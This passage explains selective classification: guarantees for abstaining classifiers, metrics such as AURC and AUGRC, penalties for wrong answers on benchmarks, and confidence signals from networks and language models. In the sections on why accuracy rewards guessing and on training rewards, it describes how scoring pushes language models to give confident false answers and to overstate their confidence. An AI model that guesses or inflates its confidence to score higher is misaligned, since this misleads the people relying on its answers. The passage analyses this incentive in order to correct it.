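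For a 1% error cap, the list must also start with a threshold that answers at least 688 of the labelled cases, or more if the classifier makes any errors on them. A stricter threshold that answers only 50 cases would fail the cap even if all 50 answers were right, and the search would end there.

### Guarantees on average

Conformal risk control needs a much smaller safety margin, but its guarantee is weaker. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the original rule. For n labelled cases with losses between 0 and 1, it chooses the smallest θ that satisfies

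(1/(n + 1)) · [Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + 1] ≤ α

The extra 1 is the largest loss that a new case could have. With 999 labelled cases and a cap α of 5%, the losses can total at most 49, whereas the simple rule would allow about 50. This guarantees only that the expected loss on a new case, averaged over all the samples one might have drawn, is at most α. If a hundred hospitals each set a threshold this way, half could have an expected loss of 1% and the other half 9%, and the average would still meet the 5% cap. SGR gives each hospital a high probability of staying below the cap.

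The rule also assumes that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case. Selective classification violates this assumption. Angelopoulos assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer and α to an abstention, so the average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. When a higher threshold turns an answer into an abstention, the loss falls from 1 to α if the answer was wrong but rises from 0 to α if it was right. For losses like this, the original rule can fail arbitrarily badly.

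Angelopoulos shows that an approximate guarantee is still possible if the threshold is stable, meaning that it hardly moves when one labelled case is removed. Let K be the largest number of ranks that it moves when any single case is left out. The expected loss then exceeds α by at most

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

For example, with a cap of 5%, 1,000 labelled cases and an average K of 5, the excess is at most 0.95 percentage points. Dividing this by coverage gives the excess in the error rate among answers. At 50% coverage, that is at most 1.9 points, so the error rate among answers could be up to 6.9%.

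Angelopoulos analyses the simple rule here from the start of this section, which takes the loosest threshold whose observed error rate is within the cap. The analysis doesn't contradict Zhou and Wang's simulations, because a rule can be close to its target on average and still exceed it about half the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many systems someone is setting thresholds for, since overshoots may average out across many.

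MAPIE, a Python library that implements these methods, makes a similar distinction for models that assign several labels to one input. It uses conformal risk control for recall (the share of true labels that the model finds) and Learn then Test for precision (the share of the labels it assigns that are correct). Precision, like selective risk, can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

### Groups and changing data

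All of these guarantees apply to the average error rate over the answered cases. Suppose 95% of a system's answers are for ordinary mammograms, with an error rate of 1%, and 5% are for women with breast implants, with an error rate of 20%. The selective risk is 1.95%, so the system meets a 2% cap despite its high error rate for women with implants.

Zhou and Wang found differences of this size in a detector of AI-generated images. They set its threshold with a certified 20% cap on the error rate, using a mixture of real images and fakes from seven generators. Among the images it accepted, the detector misclassified 0% to 2% of fakes from BigGAN and GLIDE as real, but 23% to 30% of those from Midjourney and VQDM.

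The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of groups changes after someone sets the threshold. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups with different error rates, then set thresholds using the Clopper–Pearson bound with a cap of 10% and δ = 0.1. When both the calibration and the test data included all six groups, the error rate never exceeded the cap in 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the cap in 27 of 100. In the experiment with fake images, the result depended on which generators were missing from the calibration data. The detector's error rate exceeded a cap of 20% in every run where all three of the hardest generators appeared only in the test data, and in no run where at most one of them did.

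More labelled cases from the old groups would not have helped, because the bound was already correct for those groups as a population. Zhou and Wang tried computing a separate threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. This reduced the failures in the simulation from 27 to 1, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The method still doesn't guarantee the error rate for a group missing from the calibration data.

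### Language models and cached responses

The same methods work for a language model that answers questions, as long as something can mark each answer right or wrong. In *COIN* (2026), Wang, Duan and colleagues have the model generate one answer per question and keep it only if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. They aim to limit the selective risk, the share of kept answers that are wrong, which they call the false discovery rate. They test thresholds with the Clopper–Pearson bound and choose the loosest one that passes along with every stricter one. Like fixed-sequence testing, this avoids dividing δ among the thresholds.

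Taken literally, Wang and colleagues' formula would never accept an answer, because the strictest threshold keeps a single answer and its bound is far above any useful cap. With a cap of 10% and δ = 0.05, even a threshold that keeps no wrong answers must keep at least 29 answers to pass, so in practice the search has to start at a threshold that keeps about 29 or more. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions, open trivia questions and questions about images, and report that it stayed within the chosen error rates and kept more correct answers than an earlier method. For open questions, "correct" means whatever the marking function accepts, so if it approves false answers, the true error rate may exceed the cap.

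*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) applies such guarantees to personal assistants that receive the same requests many times. A small classifier assigns each request to an intent, such as checking the weather or turning off the lights. If the classifier is confident enough, the assistant reuses a stored response for that intent. Otherwise, the assistant passes the request to a large language model, which is slower and more expensive. The classifier may pick the wrong intent, causing the assistant to carry out the wrong action.

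Basu used 549 labelled requests with eight intents to set thresholds, with δ = 0.1, and measured coverage on the remaining requests. The results show how much the choice of bound and testing procedure matters:

| Cap | Hoeffding, δ divided among 100 thresholds | Hoeffding, fixed sequence | Clopper–Pearson, fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no threshold passes | no threshold passes | 48.5% |
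| 5% | no threshold passes | 51.5% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 73.8% | 94.0% | 100% |

With the error rate capped at 10%, the classifier was accurate enough to answer every request. The other two methods withheld answers only because their bounds were loose.

Basu's cap, though, limits the share of all requests that the classifier both answers and gets wrong, whereas selective risk divides that share by coverage. Not dividing by coverage makes the statistics easier, because the calculation always uses all 549 requests and a very strict threshold can pass. But a classifier that answered 10% of requests and got every one wrong would also meet a 10% cap. On a harder set with 20 intents and 134 labelled requests for calibration, the same cap gave a coverage of 18.5% with the Clopper–Pearson bound, so the guarantee would allow up to 54% of the reused responses to be wrong.

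Basu also tried to certify each intent separately, because some intents can have a high error rate even when a guarantee holds for all requests together. On the set with eight intents, only calendar checks had enough labelled requests (167) to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%. The other seven intents had between 32 and 78 each.

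## Scoring a model that may abstain

To compare models, or confidence scores for the same network, researchers reduce each risk-coverage curve to a single number. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same models differently. The table applies six of them to the earlier ten-case example, in which the classifier is wrong at ranks 5, 8 and 10.

| Measure | What it tells you | Value |
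|---|---|---|
| Risk at 80% coverage | Error rate among the answers when the model answers 80% of cases | 25% |
| Coverage at 15% risk | Largest share of cases it can answer with an error rate of at most 15% | 70% |
| AUROC | How often a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one | 0.81 |
| AURC | Selective risk, averaged over all coverages | 0.128 |
| E-AURC | How far AURC is above that of a perfect ranking | 0.063 |
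| AUGRC | Wrong answers as a share of all cases, averaged over all coverages | 0.10 |

### Single points on the curve

Risk at a fixed coverage is easy to explain to a user, but it depends on the coverage chosen. *ShiftGuard* reports it at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. In the ten-case example, the risks at those levels are 20%, 14.3%, 25% and 22.2%, so a developer who published only the figure for 70% would be reporting the lowest of the four. Coverage at a fixed risk can also change sharply when the cap changes slightly. The classifier can answer four cases with a cap of 14% and seven with a cap of 15%.

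Either measure is realistic only if the threshold comes from separate data. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports coverage at the threshold that SGR returns, so the figure reflects the coverage lost to the safety margin. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, fixed the coverage instead and compared 18 methods on 44 datasets. Besides error rates, they checked whether coverage on new cases matched the target and whether a method abstained disproportionately often on one class. No method was best on every criterion, and most did not differ statistically significantly in performance.

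### Areas under the curve

If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. The example has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. The wrong answer at rank 5 scores higher than the right ones at ranks 6, 7 and 9, and the wrong answer at rank 8 scores higher than the right one at rank 9. The other 17 pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

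AUROC measures only how well a model's confidence scores rank its correct answers above its wrong ones, not how often the model is right. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a higher AUROC doesn't always mean higher accuracy averaged over all coverages, so tuning a method for AUROC can make its answers worse.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, does take accuracy into account. If Rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident answers out of N cases, then

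AURC = (1/N) · Σₖ Rₖ

The ten selective risks in the example add up to 1.28, so their average is 0.128, and lower is better. When several cases have the same score, *ShiftGuard* averages over their possible orders, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the cases in the file.

A random ranking has the same expected risk at every coverage, so its AURC is the model's error rate. A model with a 5% error rate and useless confidence scores therefore has an AURC of about 0.05, much better than the 0.128 of the classifier in the example, even though that classifier's scores are informative.

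Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, tried to separate ranking from accuracy by subtracting the AURC of the ideal ordering, which puts every error last. For a large sample with error rate r, this ideal is approximately

r + (1 − r) · ln(1 − r)

In the ten-case example, moving the errors to ranks 8, 9 and 10 gives an AURC of 0.065. The original ranking's AURC is 0.063 higher, and this excess is its E-AURC. A perfect ranking has an E-AURC of 0, whatever the error rate.

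But E-AURC still depends on accuracy when the ranking is imperfect. For random scores, it equals −(1 − r) · ln(1 − r), which is 0.25 for a model with a 30% error rate and 0.09 for one with a 10% error rate. The second model scores much better, although both rankings are worthless. Luís Felipe Cattelan and Danilo Silva proposed rescaling the excess so that a random ranking always gets 1. On that scale, the classifier in the example gets 0.27.

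### How much should a confident error count?

An error at rank k raises the selective risk by 1/k at that rank, by 1/(k + 1) at the next, and so on through the last rank. In a sample of ten, an error adds 0.293 to AURC at rank 1, 0.085 at rank 5 and 0.01 at rank 10. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes an error's weight in large samples as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one with higher confidence than 99% of cases.

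In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too much weight for a few confident errors. They propose using the generalised risk, which is the number of errors among the answered cases divided by all N cases rather than by the number answered. In the example, it is 0.1 from rank 5 to rank 7, 0.2 at ranks 8 and 9, and 0.3 at rank 10. The average over all ten ranks is the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Its value of 0.10 means that, at a coverage picked at random, the classifier would be expected to answer 10% of all cases wrongly. The amount an error adds to AUGRC falls linearly with its rank, from 0.10 at rank 1 to 0.06 at rank 5 and 0.01 at rank 10.

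A model can't lower this area just by abstaining more, because it averages over every coverage from nearly zero to 100%.

For large samples, AUGRC depends only on AUROC and the accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

Improving either one while keeping the other fixed always improves AUGRC, but not always AURC. For example, two hypothetical models each answer ten cases. Model A is wrong at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and model B at ranks 4, 6, 7 and 8.

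| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% | A |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 | A |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.19 | A |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 50% | A |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.256 | B |
| E-AURC | 0.259 | 0.143 | B |

Model A is right more often and ranks its answers better, but it has the worse AURC. Its error at rank 1 accounts for 90% of that AURC. Model B is safer for someone who answers at most three cases, and model A for anyone who answers six or more.

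Traub and colleagues found the same reversal with real networks on CIFAR-10. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with Deep Gamblers, a method that gives the network an extra output for abstaining. Deep Gamblers had the higher accuracy and AUROC but the worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors were made with very high confidence. They inspected the images behind those few errors and found them ambiguous or mislabeled. A label error at the top of the confidence ranking can thus worsen a method's AURC more than many real mistakes further down.

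They also ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of them. This shows that the choice of measure matters in practice, but it doesn't show which measure is right.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, defend AURC's heavy weight on confident errors. They train language models with a version of AURC as the reward, and argue that the most confident answers deserve more attention because they are still accepted as the threshold rises. That is a good reason to weight confident errors more than others, but AUGRC does this too. AURC adds further weight by dividing by coverage, which makes sense if the model may operate at very low coverage, where one error among ten answers matters a lot to the people relying on them. Few users would want a model that answers only 1% of cases, yet AURC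 gives that coverage as much weight as 90%.

AUGRC therefore seems the better summary when nobody knows how people will use the model. When the intended coverage is known, the risk at that coverage is more informative than any area. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a method can score better on area because it does well at coverages of 50% to 70%, yet be the worse choice at 80%. Traub and colleagues suggest computing only part of the area when some coverages are irrelevant.

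*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses AUGRC to compare ways of training networks to withstand images altered to fool them. Two of the methods with the highest accuracy on altered images had a comparatively poor AUGRC. Since higher accuracy improves AUGRC, their confidence scores must have been considerably worse at identifying errors.

With the 0/1 loss, none of these measures reflects how serious an error is. Suppose two medical assistants are wrong at the same ranks, but one is confidently wrong about a drug dose and the other about a clinic's opening hours. They get the same curve and the same value on every measure in the first table. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC, E-AURC and any other measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers. It also shows that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from a measure that includes the costs.

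### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most leaderboards for language models rank them by accuracy over all questions and don't use a risk-coverage curve. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model's confidence picks out its errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

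Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that accuracy also encourages models to make things up. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then:

- answering earns p points on average
- saying "I don't know" earns 0 points

Guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p, the chance that the guess is correct, is above zero. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no false statements. If it guesses, it averages a score of 64 and 36 false statements. A leaderboard based on this score would usually rank the guessing model higher.

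Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" could score below a passable answer containing false statements. In several of the other benchmarks, a language model also decides whether an answer is right, so a convincing wrong answer may earn a point. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same problem in four widely used older tests, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

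The calculation shows which behaviour scores best, but not how much the scoring contributes to guessing by real models. A benchmark's scoring affects training directly only if developers train on that benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that developers do train on. A model trained on it receives zero reward both for a wrong number and for declining. Other benchmarks can encourage guessing only indirectly, through developers who want to rank high on the leaderboard.

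Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made the case again in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions are impossible to answer. Better models therefore won't remove the need to score abstentions sensibly.

### Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

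The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose k points. Answering then earns p − k · (1 − p) on average, which is above zero when

p > k / (1 + k)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, one sets t = k / (1 + k) and solves for the penalty:

k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold t of 50% requires a penalty k of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + k, which equals 1 / (1 − t). The loss from abstaining is therefore 1 − t times the loss from an error.

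The size of the penalty can change which model scores higher. Suppose that on 100 questions, model C gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10, while model D gets 45 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 50.

| Penalty | Confidence threshold | Score of model C | Score of model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −30 | 30 |
| 9 | 90% | −210 | 0 |

Model C wins only if the penalty is below 0.6. If the test doesn't announce its penalty, the comparison depends partly on how cautious each developer guessed the model should be. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions for every question to include the threshold and the penalty. Model C could then abstain more often when the penalty is higher, and one model could be the best at every threshold. Some exams for people already work this way, such as India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine,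 and the American SAT used to.

Researchers can then check whether a model follows the instructions by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for a model answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold t and abstaining otherwise. The model doesn't have to state a probability. They want to add such thresholds to the main benchmarks because they expect a few separate hallucination tests to have little influence while the most prominent leaderboards still reward guessing.

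*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids picking a threshold by averaging over all of them. The model gives an answer with a stated confidence s, and the scoring treats this as an answer at every threshold below s and an abstention at every threshold above it. Multiplying the points by 1 − t, so that large penalties don't dominate, gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then:

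- s − s²/2 if the answer is right
- −s²/2 if it is wrong

If the true probability of being right is p, the expected reward is p · s − s²/2, which is highest when s equals p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. Apart from a factor of 2, this reward is the same as giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

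Luo and colleagues object that such a reward targets calibration rather than ranking. They report that training on their version of AURC gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than training on accuracy alone or combined with the Brier score.

### Leaderboards with penalties

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores models on 6,000 factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Its main index ranges from −100 to 100. A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, the same as one that never answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the model it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't include the penalty or the 50% threshold that follows from it, so it falls short of what Kalai and colleagues ask for.

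A model with higher accuracy can have a lower index. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and according to the blog Live in the Future, it had the highest accuracy yet recorded on the benchmark, 57%, but was confidently wrong nearly nine times out of ten when it didn't know the answer. If that rate applies to the remaining 43% of questions, it answered about 38% of all questions wrongly and its index was about 19. A model that got 45% right would have a higher index if it answered fewer than 26% wrongly and abstained on the rest.

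*Know2Guess* (2026) counts needless abstentions as well as wrong answers. It combines questions that a model should answer with questions on which it should abstain. Llama-3-8B answered 41% of the first kind correctly but abstained on only 11% of the second. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered, and its overall reliability score was 0.47. The published figures for other models suggest that this score is the share of all questions that a model handles correctly, whether by answering or abstaining, and that about a fifth of the questions call for abstention. If so, Qwen3-8B answered about 34% of the answerable questions correctly, and Llama-3-8B's overall score would be about 0.35. Llama-3-8B would then rank above Qwen3-8B on accuracy on answerable questions but below it on the overall score.

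If the score works this way, it still rewards some guessing. On a question the model should answer, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so a model that recognises it should answer but doesn't know the answer has the same reason to guess as on an ordinary accuracy test.

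## Where confidence comes from and when it misleads

A confidence threshold can only be as good as the score it is applied to. One can compute this score from a trained network or train the network to produce it.

### Scores from a trained network

The softmax response requires no extra computation, because the network already computes the softmax values to choose a label. Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why it works, but they offered some evidence from a network that classifies handwritten digits. Among the 128 neurons in its second-to-last layer, those that respond to an 8 were much more active when the network correctly labelled an image "8" than when it gave that label to another digit. The last layer computes the softmax values from the activity of these 128 neurons, so a mistaken "8" should usually get a lower score.

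However, the softmax function only compares the labels with each other. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 give a softmax response of 0.67, and so do −8, −9 and −10, because only the differences matter. A picture that looks little like any of the labels can therefore get a high score, as long as one label fits much better than the others.

Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this after training, running the same image through the network many times with different neurons switched off each time. The more the softmax value of the most probable label varies between passes, the lower the confidence score. On the CIFAR collections, this method gave almost the same risk-coverage curves as the softmax response, but in the ImageNet comparison described earlier, it made more than twice as many errors.

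A third option is an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points. Averaging their softmax responses makes a confident mistake by one network count for less if the others disagree. An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as long to train as a single network.

### Training a network to select cases

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argue that a network allowed to skip some cases shouldn't have to learn all of them equally well. They compare this to an exam with ten questions, each on a different topic, where students choose five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who has to study all ten.

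SelectiveNet is a network in which a shared body of layers extracts features from the input, and three "heads" use these features:

- The prediction head f gives a label.
- The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if this number is above a threshold.
- The auxiliary head h also gives a label, but only during training.

For a target coverage c, training minimises

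L = α · [r(f, g) + λ · max(0, c − φ(g))²] + (1 − α) · r(h)

Here φ(g) is the coverage and r(f, g) is the selective risk, both computed on the training cases by weighting each case by g. The middle term penalizes answering too few cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, so with a target coverage of 80%, the penalty is 0.32 at a coverage of 70% and 0.0032 at 79%. Above the target there is no penalty.

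The last term, r(h), is the auxiliary head's average loss over all training cases. Without it, the network would settle on an easy 80% of the cases before it had learned useful features, and then fit those cases too closely. The auxiliary head makes the shared body learn from every case. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave both parts of the loss equal weight (α = 0.5).

The penalty controls coverage only roughly. A network trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 answered 77% of the test images. One can correct this by choosing the threshold on g from held-out images, which need no labels, because coverage depends only on the scores. After this correction, the error rates on CIFAR-10 were:

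| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Softmax response | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% | 4.58% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | 2.92% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | 1.08% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% | 0.43% |

At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet made about a quarter fewer errors than the softmax response, or about seven fewer in 7,000 answers. But it needs a new network for each target coverage, whereas the softmax response needs only a new threshold.

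### Does special training help?

Pugnana and colleagues found much less reason to prefer specially trained networks in their benchmark of 18 methods. At every coverage they tried, from 70% to 99%, the averaged softmax response of an ensemble had the best average rank for error rate, but at least nine other methods did not differ from it significantly. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the best methods at one or more coverages.

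To compare easy and hard datasets, they divided each method's error rate by that of a classifier that always gives the most common label. On tasks with more than two labels, this ratio at 70% coverage was 0.117 for the ensemble and 0.127 for a single network's softmax response. One of the worst methods trains a separate model to predict the loss on each case. Its ratio was 0.256 at both 99% and 70% coverage, so abstaining on more cases did not help on this measure.

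The comparison may be a little unfair to SelectiveNet, because the team tuned its settings for three target coverages and reused them for the other four to save computing time. Still, the softmax response is a sensible default, since a method that beats it on a few image collections may not do so elsewhere. Ensembles are worth considering when there is enough computing power to train them. Rabanser and Papernot also found that ensembles of five networks came closest to the ideal ordering on CIFAR-100.

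### Why real curves miss the ideal

Suppose a classifier is right on a fraction a of all cases. With a perfect ordering, its accuracy at coverage c would be 100% when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy the selective classification gap. In the earlier ten-case example, the ideal accuracy at 50% coverage is 100% and the actual accuracy is 80%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. The average gap over all coverages equals E-AURC.

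They show where the gap comes from by bounding it with a sum of five terms:

| Source | What goes wrong | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input doesn't settle what the label is | Cleaner or repeated labels, though true ambiguity remains |
| Approximation error | The network is less accurate than the best possible classifier | A larger network |
| Ranking error | Some likely mistakes get higher scores than likely right answers | Ensembles, or scores that use more of the network's features |
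| Statistical noise | The held-out sample is small | More held-out cases |
| Optimisation error and distribution shift | Training stops short of the best solution, or new cases differ from old ones | Better training, and methods designed for changing data |

Bayes noise often puts the ideal out of reach. If a thousand scans look identical and 70% come from women with cancer, the best classifier labels every scan "suspicious" and is right 70% of the time. The ideal curve has no errors up to 70% coverage, but because the scans are identical, no score can separate the correct labels from the wrong ones. The error rate stays around 30% at any coverage, and a better network wouldn't help.

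The statistical term shrinks with the square root of the number of held-out cases, so halving it requires four times as many cases. The terms also overlap. A larger network, for example, often makes fewer mistakes and ranks them better, so one can't simply tell how much of the gap comes from each source.

Recalibration with a strictly increasing map removes none of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot write that such a map reduces the approximation error, but that term depends only on the predicted labels and on which cases the classifier answers, and the map changes neither. (The formula they print for this term also needs correcting. With two labels, 0 and 1, it gives zero for a classifier that always predicts 1 and is wrong 90% of the time.)

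Temperature scaling can reduce the ranking error, but only slightly. On CIFAR-100, it made three networks much better calibrated but left the gap almost unchanged. Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for instance, gives all scores within an interval the same value, so the classifier has to choose among those cases at random.

To reduce the ranking error substantially, a method must use information that the confidence score doesn't contain. Rabanser and Papernot suggest testing for such information by training a second model to predict, from the first network's features, which of that network's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the ranking can still improve.

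### Data unlike the training data

A classifier may reject a case because it lies close to the boundary between two labels (ambiguity rejection) or because it looks unlike anything in the training data (novelty rejection). Selective classification mainly deals with ambiguity, and a confidence score that works well on ambiguous cases may fail badly on novel ones.

Pugnana and colleagues tested this with images made of random pixels, which a good selective classifier should always reject. None of the 16 methods rejected all of them on every dataset. The second-best method, an ensemble that averages softmax responses, labelled 70% of the random images when its threshold was set to answer 99% of ordinary images, and 22% when it was set to answer 70%. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the random images at every threshold.

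The best method on this test was an ensemble that measures how spread out the networks' combined predictions are. It accepted 46% of the random images at the 99% setting and 15% at the 70% setting. But on ordinary errors, it was significantly worse than the top methods at one or more coverage levels. The choice of score therefore depends on whether users expect ambiguous cases or unfamiliar ones.

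Less extreme changes than random pixels also cause problems. In the London mammography services described earlier, the system still ranked scans well, so the team only had to adjust the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot found that the ranking can also get worse. They used CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of artificial corruption, and a cancer detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital than the training images. The further the data moved from the training data, the further the curves fell below the ideal. A new threshold can't fully fix this, because confident mistakes stay mixed in with the right answers.

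### Groups that lose from abstention

Abstaining can make a classifier more accurate overall and less accurate for some groups. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. Patients who don't have a drain yet look healthy to the network, so it is often confidently wrong about them. When it does get one of them right, its confidence is low. Raising the threshold might then change its accuracy like this:

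| Patients | Answering every case | Abstaining on some |
|---|---|---|
| 900 others | 855 of 900 right (95%) | 795 of 800 right (99.4%) |
| 100 with a collapsed lung and no drain | 40 of 100 right (40%) | 10 of 50 right (20%) |
| All | 895 of 1,000 right (89.5%) | 805 of 850 right (94.7%) |

Overall accuracy rises by about five percentage points, but accuracy for patients without a drain falls by half. The gap between the groups grows from 55 points to 79. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2021 that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups and lower accuracy for some of them.

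A selective classifier can also answer cases with one label less often than cases with another. Pugnana and colleagues looked at seven two-label datasets in which the rarer label made up at most a quarter of cases. At 70% coverage, the rarer label's share among the cases SelectiveNet answered was 0.375 times its share in the whole dataset. If 20% of loan applicants default, for example, defaulters would make up 7.5% of the answered cases. SelectiveNet would then answer about 81% of the applicants who repay but 26% of those who default.

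For 11 of the 18 methods, this ratio fell below 0.5 at 70% coverage. Only two methods, both designed for data with a rare label, kept it close to 1. These groups are defined by their labels rather than by characteristics such as age or sex, but comparing coverage and error rate for each group separately works for both kinds of group.

### Confidence signals from language models

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, which makes its confidence harder to define. Researchers mostly use four kinds of signal.

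The simplest confidence score comes from token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of writing exactly that text. If the answer "1912" has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. Long answers get low products even when they are right, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.85 here. Both numbers measure how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true.

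Another signal is agreement between samples, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a hospital opened. The model writes "1912" four times, "It opened in 1912" three times, "1921" twice and "It opened in 1921" once. Seven of the ten answers mean 1912, so the agreement is 70%.

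Semantic entropy applies the same idea to the whole spread of answers. It groups samples with the same meaning, usually by having a language model check whether each answer implies the other. If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

In the hospital example, the two groups have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so the semantic entropy is 0.61. Treating the four wordings as different answers would raise it to 1.28 and make the model seem much less certain than it is. If all ten answers meant 1912, the semantic entropy would be 0. It would also be 0 if the model had learned the wrong year and repeated it every time, so neither agreement nor semantic entropy can detect a consistent mistake.

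Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which takes one answer instead of ten, but the number may carry little information. Luo and colleagues tested a model they had trained only to answer correctly. On questions chosen for a fair comparison with other training methods, it stated an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

They also tried temperature scaling on this model's stated confidence for medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 48, which squeezed scores between 0.5 and 1 into the range 0.50 to 0.62. This reduced overconfidence but did not change the risk-coverage curve.

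### Training a language model to rank its answers

Luo and colleagues therefore train the model to state more useful confidence scores. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and the training makes answers with a high reward more likely. For each step, they take 48 questions, generate 32 answers to each with a stated confidence, and rank all 1,536 answers together. If r is an answer's rank, counted from the least confident, and N is the number of answers, its weight is

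w = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

The reward is +w for a right answer and −w for a wrong one. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so a mistake in the most confident answer loses about eight times as much reward as one in the least confident. AURC gives errors these same weights but gives right answers no weight. Luo and colleagues added the positive reward so that the model would also learn from right answers.

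The incentive for a single answer is cruder than the measure it comes from. An answer with a probability p of being right has an expected reward of w · (2p − 1), which grows with w whenever p is above one half. The expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is therefore highest when the model states the highest possible confidence, just as it is for an answer with a 95% chance. Ordering the answers by p gives the highest total reward for the batch, but the training rewards each answer for its own position.

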